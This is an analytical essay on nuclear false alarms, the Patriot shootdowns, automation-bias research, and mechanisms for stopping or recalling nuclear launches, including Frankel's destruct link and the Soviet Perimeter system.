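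In June 1980, a faulty chip caused a false alarm of a missile attack. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explain that NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos.

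Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the next 33 minutes in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later. Within about two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. At 2:28 NORAD reported that all was clear, but false readings kept appearing, including 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

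Hart and Goldwater found that every command post recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between posts. Yet NORAD did not issue its formal "no" until 2:54, 29 minutes after the first reading, and a missile from Soviet territory takes about 30 minutes to arrive. The officers judged correctly and quickly, but their procedures took nearly all the available time to act on that judgement.

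One attempt to end the alarm widened it. At 2:49 an officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference, which Hart and Goldwater say was meant to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the procedure for that conference also required preparations for an attack, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Podvig could find no good reason for calling the conference. When NORAD reproduced the fault three days later, the bomber crews went to their aircraft again, and Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the conference dismissed the warning.

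Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the Soviet satellite control centre in September 1983, had less to check a warning against. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensor. The computer reported one launch, and eventually five. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, readings from other satellites matched the warning and bad weather ruled out visual confirmation. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50. In under five minutes he decided the warning was false, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, though an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff.

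Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the warning because the console gave it the highest reliability rating, which he thought impossible in those conditions. He was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the main computer, and he was on duty only because a colleague was ill. A more reliable system would have produced fewer false alarms but given him less reason to doubt this one. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite that viewed the American missile fields from a second angle, so later officers would not have to guess in the same way.

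In 1995, Russian radar detected a real rocket that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had sent notice a month before, but it apparently never reached the radar crews. Russian officers tracked the rocket and saw within minutes that it was heading away from Russia. It fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*.

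Experts disagree about how dangerous this was. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig rated the danger 3 out of 10. He doubted that the alarm reached President Yeltsin that day, and noted that standard Russian procedure was to wait for nuclear detonations before launching.

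### What the safe endings cannot show

All four alarms ended safely, but we can infer very little about the odds from four cases. If each had carried a 30 per cent chance of nuclear use, all four would still have ended safely about 24 per cent of the time. Hart and Goldwater report a larger set of cases, the 147 conferences that American officers held on possible threats to North America in the 18 months to June 1980. If the risk had been the same in each conference, the safe record would make a failure rate above about 2 per cent unlikely. But most of them were probably easy to resolve, so we can learn little from them about how officers would handle a hard one.

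The sample is also biased. If one of these alarms had led to a large nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it. Governments have kept many records secret, so historians cannot tell how many other close calls there were. And a safe ending doesn't prove that the supervisor prevented a war. Chatham House says the Soviet Union probably planned to launch only once it was under attack, so other safeguards might have prevented a launch even if Petrov had confirmed the warning.

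According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the American alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. When journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 what would happen if Soviet officers detected the American alert and reacted to it, an official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

That question describes a feedback loop, and none is known to have developed in these four cases. The designed check might not work on the invented border. American officers in 1979 and 1980 were reassured because working sensors detected nothing, but a radar that drones have just destroyed also detects nothing. Russian officers faced a similar problem in 1995, when they considered whether a single missile was meant to blind their radars before a larger attack.

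### The Patriot shootdowns

Air defence crews have much less time than nuclear warning officers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery's software misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew could have refused to fire, but they accepted the classification and shot the aircraft down.

Commanders responded by ordering Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on stand-by, which stopped them from firing. This counts as a reset here because people could consider each threat before making the weapons ready. The reset failed when an operator brought a battery to ready while it was still in auto-fire mode. Because the battery no longer needed anyone's approval, this was in effect an order to fire, and the battery shot down an American F/A-18. A safer design would have returned the battery to manual mode whenever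 it went on stand-by.

Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign hit friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by a practice of defaulting to automatic settings.

Scharre draws a more favourable lesson about supervision, which is that people failed to prevent either shootdown but kept the errors from multiplying. A fully autonomous battery with the same flaw might have kept attacking friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but it depends on having time between engagements. The commanders in Iraq could change their orders after the first loss, but the western battery on the invented border can fire all sixteen of its missiles in about a minute.

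### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

The Tornado crew's error resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

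Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge and experience were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most.

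Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate how often people accepted wrong advice, because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent.

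The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is probably inflated. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of those rounds included AI advice, or roughly 519 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept that answer may have been counted as rejecting the advice.

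The cadets' result is encouraging, but it does not show that training caused the difference. The cadets had also done better in the practice rounds, with 77 per cent correct against 52, although the gap in accepting wrong advice remained after adjusting for this. They took part for a little course credit and were under no threat of attack. The test also did not cover errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine raises no alarm. Someone supervising an automatic battery is especially likely to make that error.

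Evidence about serving officers is thinner. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The survey did not test whether they could catch the AI's mistakes. Another military study, whose abstract appears in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), found strong algorithm aversion instead of the expected automation bias, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. If this aversion carries over to nuclear decisions, leaders may be more likely to distrust a warning than to act on it. That would help with a false alarm but could delay the response to a real attack.

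Time pressure may weaken this caution. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, and found clear automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases. When they were short of time, they relied more on the AI's estimates, and the mistakes they made by following it were more severe. But the AI also seemed to offset some of the general loss of accuracy under time pressure, so removing it would not necessarily have improved their decisions.

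A supervisor can stop a feedback loop without catching every mistake. Suppose a person on each side must approve every response that side makes in an exchange with a gain of 1.2. If they each reject more than one response in six, the gain falls below 1 and the exchange dies out. If only the western side has a supervisor, that person has to reject about a third. Waiting for approval also lengthens the cycle. Even the civilians in the experiments did far better than this standard requires.

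But an officer in a real exchange faces a harder question than they did. They had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and the picture contained the answer. On the invented border, the western officer can correctly see that six eastern drones are attacking a radar, but still has to decide whether they are the start of a raid or an automatic response to the loss of one drone. An officer could identify every drone correctly and still approve every response, which would leave the gain at 1.2.

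### Would AI give leaders more time?

AI might help by confirming or dismissing warnings sooner. Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that point to a broken sensor. In the earlier example, officers spent 10 of the 15 warning minutes on checks. If AI did those checks in 4 minutes, leaders would have 11 minutes to decide instead of 5.

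The four false warnings suggest where this would work. In 1979 and 1980, software could have exposed the error in seconds, without AI, by comparing the displays with the sensor data. After the 1980 alarms, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to make the same comparison themselves, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

AI might have helped Petrov less. A computer had already compared the satellite data with what a launch should look like, and it had wrongly reported a launch with the highest confidence. A better program could have made the same mistake if nobody had trained it on sunlight reflected at that angle. In 1995 the object was a rocket that looked like a missile, and the missing information was in a letter. Software might have calculated the rocket's path sooner, but it could not have taken the letter into account unless someone had entered it.

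Faster checking also gives leaders more time to think only if they don't use the time saved to act sooner. Kahn and colleagues describe how the American military used Maven, an AI system for finding targets, in the 2026 war with Iran. It reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, which helped them strike thousands of targets in a short period. The military used the time it saved to attack faster. A nuclear command could likewise expect leaders to decide earlier whenever its software confirmed a warning sooner.

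The opposing claim is that AI turns approval into a formality. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) reviews evidence that people's judgement can weaken even when they keep formal authority, because the system changes what they pay attention to and how confident they feel. Podvig's history of June 1980 shows how this might happen in a warning centre. Officers had sensor data showing no attack but still gave weight to a display of random numbers. He asks what they would have done with an assessment from a sophisticated AI system, and whether calling NORAD would have helped if NORAD did not know how the system had reached that assessment.

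Those numbers were also absurd, which made the error easier to spot. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now tend to be plausible. A false assessment that gave a sensible number of missiles and a likely target, with reasons for both, would have lacked some of the clues that officers used in 1980 and the one that Petrov relied on. Accurate systems can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

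The same AI system can both give officers more time and make their approval a formality. It is most likely to add time when it checks the warning equipment for faults, because officers can compare its findings with the raw data. It is more likely to make approval a formality when it interprets an opponent's intentions, because officers may have nothing to compare its answer with. Keeping a separate source of data in front of the officers would help. It would also help to let them report that they do not trust the display and cannot explain it, an option Podvig thinks the 1980 checklists lacked.

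A military could measure how carefully its officers check AI assessments before approving them by putting false assessments into exercises and counting how many the officers reject. It would have to keep the test data off live displays, because test data appearing on live displays caused the 1979 false alarm.

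## When can a nuclear strike still be stopped?

If warning officers accept a false alarm as real, a nuclear strike still depends on the president, a command centre and the crews who fire the weapons. In the American system, most chances to stop it run out in about 20 minutes. Bombers can turn back for hours afterwards, but missiles can't be recalled once launched.

### From warning to launch

*Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) gives a minute-by-minute timetable for an American launch on warning, assuming that Russia attacks only with intercontinental missiles. Bruce Blair served in an underground missile launch centre in Montana during the Cold War and later studied nuclear command. The last column is inferred from his account.

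| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | Who can still stop the American strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect hot exhaust | Warning teams |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Warning teams |
| 4–9 | Officers contact the president and available advisers | Warning teams |
| 9–10 | An officer briefs the president on the threat and the options | Warning teams, president |
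| 10–17 | Ground radars look for the missiles; the president decides | Warning teams, president |
| 17–20 | The president proves his identity; the command centre sends a coded order | President, if a cancellation arrives in time |
| 20–22 | Missile crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals | Crews, if the order fails their checks |
| 22–27 | Missiles leave their silos | Nobody, once a missile has gone |
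| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin firing | President, if a cancellation reaches them first |
| 50–60 | American missile warheads land | Nobody |
| 8–12 hours | Bombers begin releasing weapons | President, by recalling them |

Ground radars are a good check on a false satellite alarm because they detect the missiles themselves rather than their heat. But they may not confirm an attack until minute 15, and the timetable calls for a decision by minute 17. Warning crews also have a reason to hurry. Blair writes that in the two most frightening American false alarms, crews took eight minutes to cancel the warning instead of the permitted three, and were fired immediately.

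Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War* that the president can ride out an attack instead of launching. Nobody else can veto a launch order. The defence secretary has no formal role in confirming the order, and senior advisers on the call only listen unless the president asks for their views. During the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Pentagon to contact him or Henry Kissinger before acting on any unexpected nuclear order from President Nixon. Blair doubts that officials today could improvise a check like this in time.

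Crews then receive a message about half the length of a tweet. Dumbacher notes that they must carry out all legal orders, but a message that short gives them little basis for judging whether an order is lawful or sensible. They can only check that the order is genuine, and even that check depends on the people who send it. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

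Submarine crews have some extra protection against false launch orders. According to *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), Pentagon investigators found in the 1990s that hackers could take over a radio station that sent launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The navy changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected order. The air force did not do the same for its silo crews, because a delay could leave their missiles in the ground when an attack arrived.

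A cancellation could also stop more of the submarines' missiles than of the silo missiles. Blair says that during the Cold War all forces held codes for a termination order, which set a time for launches to stop. Under the timetable, a false alarm would become obvious at about minute 30, when no warheads arrived. By then the silo missiles would have launched, but the submarines would still be preparing, because their missiles' guidance systems take about 12 minutes to start. If a similar termination order exists today, sending it at that point might keep the submarines' missiles in their tubes, provided the submarines received it.

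A submarine attack on the United States would leave less time for all of this, and cruise missiles fired from near the coast might arrive without warning.

Other nuclear states have different timetables, and most have published little about them. Blair writes that the Soviet Union also adopted launch on warning and built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliation. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), Britain and France were thought to keep their submarine missiles at lower alert than the United States and Russia. China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan stored their warheads apart from their missiles, and having to join the two before launching gives a government more time to change its mind. China has since expanded its arsenal considerably, so its practice may have changed.

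### Locks and two-person rules

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons assigned to NATO commands (The White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962). They protect against theft and unauthorized use by troops. A lock can be useful even if it can be bypassed, and Blair says officials assess how long bypassing each type would take.

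Missiles rely mainly on codes other than those for permissive action links to prevent unauthorized launch. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) explains that technicians open the links before they fit the warheads. Crews then need an unlock code, which arrives with the launch order, to arm and fire the missiles. Crews of the American silo-based Minuteman missiles needed no unlock code before 1977.

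Two-person rules add another barrier. Five crews of two control each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles, and launching them normally takes votes from two crews. A single crew's vote can also launch the whole squadron, but only after a timer of at least 30 minutes runs out, and any other surviving crew can veto it. This lets the squadron retaliate if an attack has destroyed the other four crews. The arrangement is fail-deadly, meaning that silence or a breakdown leads to an attack, unlike a fail-safe arrangement, which does less when something breaks.

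None of these barriers stops a mistaken order from the president, because they test whether the order is authentic. An order based on a false warning is still authentic, and it contains the code that opens the lock. Two officers can follow every rule, agree that the order is authentic and launch in response to an attack that never happened.

The locks are also hard to close again. A president who orders a limited strike can send a code that unlocks only the chosen missiles. But Blair and his co-authors think a president who fears losing contact would be tempted to release the universal code, which unlocks all of them. If a ceasefire followed, crews and command posts would still have that code, and much of the force could stay unlocked until it was replaced. Replacing it takes about a day at a missile base and longer for submarines, which may need days or weeks to return to port.

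Two other measures guard against technical accidents. Minuteman missiles are aimed at the ocean in peacetime, so one that fired without a target command should land there. This doesn't protect against a mistaken order, which selects a wartime target at once, a switch Blair compares to changing television channels. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* mentions the second measure, in which crews parked a truck on a silo as a precaution against an accidental launch.

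### Why bombers can come back

In the 1950s, the U.S. Air Force worked out how to recall bombers. *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, written in 1958, describes crews who would fly to a set point on their route and then go home unless they received a "go" word. In tests, the word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. At that rate, if commanders sent it to 100 bombers, about five would miss it and turn back. All 100 would return if the warning was false and nobody sent the word.

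Because bombers could be recalled, the military could launch them on weak evidence. The chief of staff told the Joint Chiefs that he had ordered the alert bombers to take off automatically in a defence emergency, and warned that missiles launched on a false alarm "could not be turned back". President Eisenhower approved a version of the system that year, according to the National Security Archive. Bombers would circle near the Arctic until ordered to attack or return.

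The arrangement resembles an automated weapon's expiring permission. It works for bombers because they have fuel, a crew and somewhere to land. Bombers are also slow, and in Blair's timetable they release their first weapons at least seven hours after the missiles have landed. Those weapons cannot be recalled after release, and a mass take-off might alarm an opponent who cannot tell whether the crews have received the order to attack.

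A missile could follow the same rule by destroying itself unless it received a "go" word in flight. But the attack that provoked the launch might also destroy the transmitters, and then all the retaliating missiles would destroy themselves. Proposals for stopping missiles therefore usually let them continue unless someone sends a destruct command.

### Frankel's destruct link

Test missiles already carry a device that lets a safety officer, who watches each flight, blow them up if they go off course. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) reports that the officer came within seconds of doing so on the third test of the Trident II submarine missile. Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed giving armed missiles a similar device, which he called a destructive action link.

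The system would have to detect an unauthorised launch, alert a control centre, decide whether to abort, send the destruct signal and inform the other countries involved. Infrared satellites and sensors at the silos would detect the launch. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for satellites to detect, so each would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch.

The control centre could be at the missile field or higher in the chain of command. Only people with the authority to order a launch can say which launches are unauthorised, so Frankel gave them the final decision to abort. A president who delegated launch authority to a general would also have to delegate the power to abort. At lower levels, different people would handle launches and aborts, so that a rogue launch crew could not also block the abort.

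The destruct signal would be a random number that matched one stored in the missile. A satellite would relay it, because the earth's curvature would block a direct signal for most of the flight. Frankel assumed that a satellite in high orbit would have ten minutes to send 50 different 32-digit codes, six times each. A transmitter of about 12 watts would be enough for this, roughly the power of a household LED bulb. The main costs would be the satellites and the changes to the warheads' re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect them on the way down.

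The flight leaves three very different opportunities:

| Stage | Approximate length | Could an abort work? |
|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 5 minutes | Yes, with explosives like those on test missiles, but there may be no time to decide |
| Midcourse, in space | 20–25 minutes | Yes, by satellite signal to each re-entry vehicle |
| Re-entry and descent | 1 minute | Hardly; hot gas round the warhead blocks radio until the last few seconds |

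The times come from *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) and apply to intercontinental missiles. A submarine missile might reach its target in half the time. Frankel thought midcourse was the best stage to rely on, because learning of a launch, assessing it and ordering an abort could easily take longer than the boost phase. A missile with several warheads may have released them by then, so each re-entry vehicle would need its own receiver.

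Cruise missiles would be easier to stop. Their onboard computers already steer them, so a command could disarm the warhead, send the missile out to sea and make it climb to where the other side could see it.

### Could an enemy use the destruct command?

Strategic Air Command, which also ran the silo missiles, refused to put destruct devices on armed missiles. Allen and Levin cite the historian Eric Schlosser's explanation. General Thomas Power, who led the command, feared that people with inside knowledge could use a recall or self-destruct device to "dud" the weapons. Soviet agents who learned the codes might destroy the whole force in flight.

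Guessing a code would almost certainly fail. A 32-digit binary code has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the receiver would accept only a few attempts. Even with 100 attempts, the chance of guessing one missile's code is about 1 in 43 million. With 100 attempts at each of 400 missiles with separate codes, the chance of destroying at least one is about 1 in 107,000.

Stealing a code is more plausible, because codes would have to change regularly and someone could intercept the new ones. Frankel proposed disguising each code with a random key that only the missile field and the control centre hold. Suppose the new code is 011010 and the key is 110110. Writing 1 where the digits match and 0 where they differ gives 010011, which the field can send over an open line. The control centre applies the same rule to 010011 and the key to recover 011010. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing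 about the code from the transmission.

Spies might still get the codes from the people or buildings that hold them. Frankel would store the codes in separate groups, so that one theft exposed only part of the force. He would also split each code among several centres. If rebuilding a code took any three of five centres, spies in two of them could not rebuild it, and an attack that destroyed two would not prevent an abort.

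Frankel's last safeguard was a second signal, the disable code, which would permanently switch off a missile's destruct receiver. A president who had irrevocably decided on war could send it before or after launch, and an enemy with stolen destruct codes could then no longer use them to destroy the missile. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was "no risk", and the disable code was meant to provide that assurance.

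The disable code answers Power's objection for a deliberate strike, but not for a launch on warning. Frankel accepted that a president who launches on warning should wait before sending the disable code, because the missiles must stay stoppable in case the warning is false. If the warning is real and the enemy has the codes for stopping the missiles, it could use them during that wait. In Blair's timetable, silo missiles start leaving at minute 22 and the first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30, so the wait could last up to eight minutes, or longer if the explosions cut the links needed to send the disable code.

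Reliability is another concern. Frankel found retired submarine commanders extremely uncomfortable with destruct links, mainly because the links would make the weapons more complicated. They disliked permissive action links even more, since these locks could prevent a captain from firing, while a destruct link would act only after launch.

### If the other side has seen the launch

An abort has to prevent retaliation as well as stop the missiles from exploding. If a false alarm led the United States to launch its silo missiles at minute 22, Russian satellites might report the launch at minute 23. Russia's timetable is not public, but if its leaders needed as long as an American president, they would decide whether to retaliate 17 minutes after the launch, at minute 39. If the president realised the mistake at minute 30, the United States would then have 9 minutes to destroy the missiles and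 convince Moscow that it had done so.

Simply disarming the warheads would be the cheapest method. Allen and Levin include it among their options, but a disarmed warhead would look the same as a live one on Russian radar. Frankel therefore rejected relying on disarming alone. A conventional explosion would be visible, but an attacker could fake one while the warhead continued towards its target. So he considered setting off the warhead itself at very low power, near the highest point of its flight, where the other side's satellites could detect the X-rays. This might be convincing for a single stray missile, but for a launch of 400 it would mean hundreds of nuclear explosions in space during a crisis.

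Frankel also wanted the launching country to send the missile's time, position and path immediately, so that the other side would know where to look. An attacker would also call its launch an accident, so the other side could easily disbelieve a message alone. Seeing the missile blow up when and where the message predicted would be much better evidence.

If Russia had already fired back, the president might refuse to order an abort, because it would destroy the American missiles while Russian ones were still coming. If Russian missiles had destruct links too, both sides could still abort, and Frankel argued that each country benefits when the other installs them. The links therefore seem best suited to stopping one missile, or a few, launched by accident or by a rogue crew. A mass launch on a false warning would do far more damage, but stopping it would require both governments to act correctly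 within minutes.

A destruct link might also encourage leaders to launch. Frankel noted that it would give them about 20 more minutes after firing to assess a warning, which would make a threat to launch on warning more believable. He recognised that a president might use this to "play chicken", but thought the history of the previous 40 years made that unlikely. The risk still matters, because if an abort succeeded 90 per cent of the time, including persuading the other side, the link would do more harm than good if it made leaders more than ten times as likely to launch by mistake.

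### The 1971 agreement and later proposals

Under Article 2 of the Accidents Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971, each country must notify the other at once of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. The country that owns the weapon must immediately make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage".

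Frankel thought it remarkable that the United States had accepted this duty and then deployed nothing that could fulfil it once a missile was in flight. He searched air force and contractors' archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of the subject. However, the duty does not explicitly require a government to build a destruct device before an accident, only to do what it can after one.

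In 2001, former senator Sam Nunn revived the idea of fitting missiles with self-destruct devices. Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, reports that Nunn proposed them for American, Russian and other countries' missiles as cheaper and better protection against accidental launches than missile defence. Two years later, the RAND Corporation analysed destruct links as one of ten ways to reduce nuclear risks between the United States and Russia. Slides by RAND researcher Mosher (2004), in *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, list a midcourse system as a step for five to seven years ahead. But *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2003) describes a seminar at which Mosher singled out a different option, sensors on each country's missile silos that would send data directly to the other country. A government could then check a warning before anyone had to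 destroy a missile.

Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, made the case again in IEEE Spectrum in 2024 for a way to disarm warheads after launch. They wanted the Pentagon to include it in Sentinel, the programme to replace the Minuteman missiles. A one-way radio link would carry the president's abort command, and crews would load the codes just before launch, so an enemy who knew the design still wouldn't have them. They argued that officials had underestimated how well modern encryption and chip security could protect such a link.

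Their case for the radio link is convincing. Satellite navigation signals already carry data at about 50 bits a second, which they say is more than enough for an abort command. Loading the codes at the last moment would also leave spies less time to steal them. But every control centre that might order the abort would need the same codes, and the president would still have to recognise the mistake and convince the other side of it before they fired. The article is mostly about protecting the command and says little about those problems.

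### The missile that landed in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan, but nobody was hurt. According to The Quint's *BrahMos ‘Misfire’*, the missile took off near Sirsa in northern India, flew for about seven minutes and hit the boundary wall of a small house. It travelled about 125 kilometres into Pakistan, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap*, or 141 according to CASS, a Pakistani think tank.

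The missile flew until it crashed, so any attempt to abort it failed. A BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound and covers 125 kilometres in a little over two minutes. A control centre like Frankel's would have had to notice the launch, identify it as an accident and send a command within that time, which is less than an American president gets to choose a response.

India had much more time to explain, but its defence ministry acknowledged the launch only two days later, after Pakistan had protested. The ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). In August the air force dismissed three officers, saying they had caused the accident by departing from standard procedures. It later told the Delhi High Court that the missile's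 combat connectors had "remained connected to the junction box", according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*. The crew should have disconnected them before a convoy moved the launcher for an inspection.

Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, notes that Pakistan did not fire back. Pakistan had reasons for restraint, since there was only one missile and it hit no military target and did not explode. But Pakistan had to wait until the missile landed to confirm that it would not explode. The two countries were also not fighting at the time. If the same mistake had happened during the fighting of May 2025, Pakistani officers would have had far more reason to treat the missile as part of an attack.

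## Why might a state refuse a system that can be stopped?

A nuclear deterrent is a threat to retaliate, and anything that can stop the retaliation also weakens the threat. An enemy might use the stop, as General Power feared with destruct devices. A broken radio link could also trigger it, or a leader who lost his nerve could use it. Retaliation saves nobody once an attack has landed, so an enemy may hope that the survivors will hold back. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) recounts a Soviet general's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev trembled when the time came to press a button and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?"

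Adding stops is more likely to undermine deterrence when a state's chance of retaliating is already low. Suppose an enemy would gain 10 from an unanswered attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. The enemy would gain on average from attacking only if the chance of retaliation were below about 9 per cent. A state with a 90 per cent chance of retaliating could add three stops, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a real order, and still have a 77 per cent chance of retaliating. With the same stops, a state that starts at 10 per cent would drop to 8.6 per cent and no longer deter the attack. Real leaders don't calculate this precisely, but the example fits the view of Horowitz and colleagues that states worried about their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation.

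### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders and cuts their communications before they can order a response. They approved a system called Perimeter in 1974 and deployed it in 1985, according to Brown and Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, uses missiles that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. These missiles would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving nuclear missiles.

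*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the communication channels and authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

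The Soviet military rehearsed the sequence on 13 November 1984, as Blair (1993) recounts in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. The General Staff sent a "fail deadly" message, containing part of the unlock codes, to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a command rocket in southern Russia, which took off automatically and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan. That missile flew to a test range in Kamchatka. In a real attack, the station's equipment would have formed the order after detecting nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications.

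Accounts differ on how much of this people would control. Blair wrote that the station needed only a small team for mechanical tasks. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records an interview with General Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, who said that light, radioactivity and a jump in air pressure would trigger the system, with "no need for anyone to push a button". General Danilevich told the same researchers that the Soviet Union had explored automatic triggers but stopped because they were too dangerous and unreliable. The journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers in a bunker who would have to decide whether to launch.

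A 1985 document suggests that Perimeter was not fully automatic. In it, Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's military industry department, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention (quoted in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, 2006). He would hardly have asked for such a system if Perimeter already was one. Podvig concludes that the automatic mode never operated, though he says nobody outside knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

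Perimeter's present status is uncertain. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a November 2018 news report in which General Viktor Yesin said the system was working and had been improved. A retired colonel had written in an earlier article that Russia took it off combat duty in June 1995. Yesin ran the missile forces' main staff then, so he is probably the better witness, but both men could be right if Russia later restored the system. Yesin did not say whether it has automatic triggers.

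### When contact is lost

American land-based missiles also react when their crews are silent, so some people compare them with Dead Hand, but they still need a valid launch order, as The War Zone explains in *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*. Crews must send a stand-down signal every six hours. If a crew does not answer the prompt within 10 minutes, the control system removes that crew from the launch sequence and checks for a command from an airborne command post. Another crew can also answer the prompt, and a missed prompt leads to further inquiries.

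| System | Effect of lost contact |
|---|---|
| Bomber waiting for a "go" word | It turns back |
| Weapon with an expiring permission | It stops firing when the permission runs out |
| American land-based missile | It can take a launch order from an aircraft, but does not launch without one |
| Perimeter, once activated | One of the conditions for a launch order is met |

The United States relied on people to respond to decapitation. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

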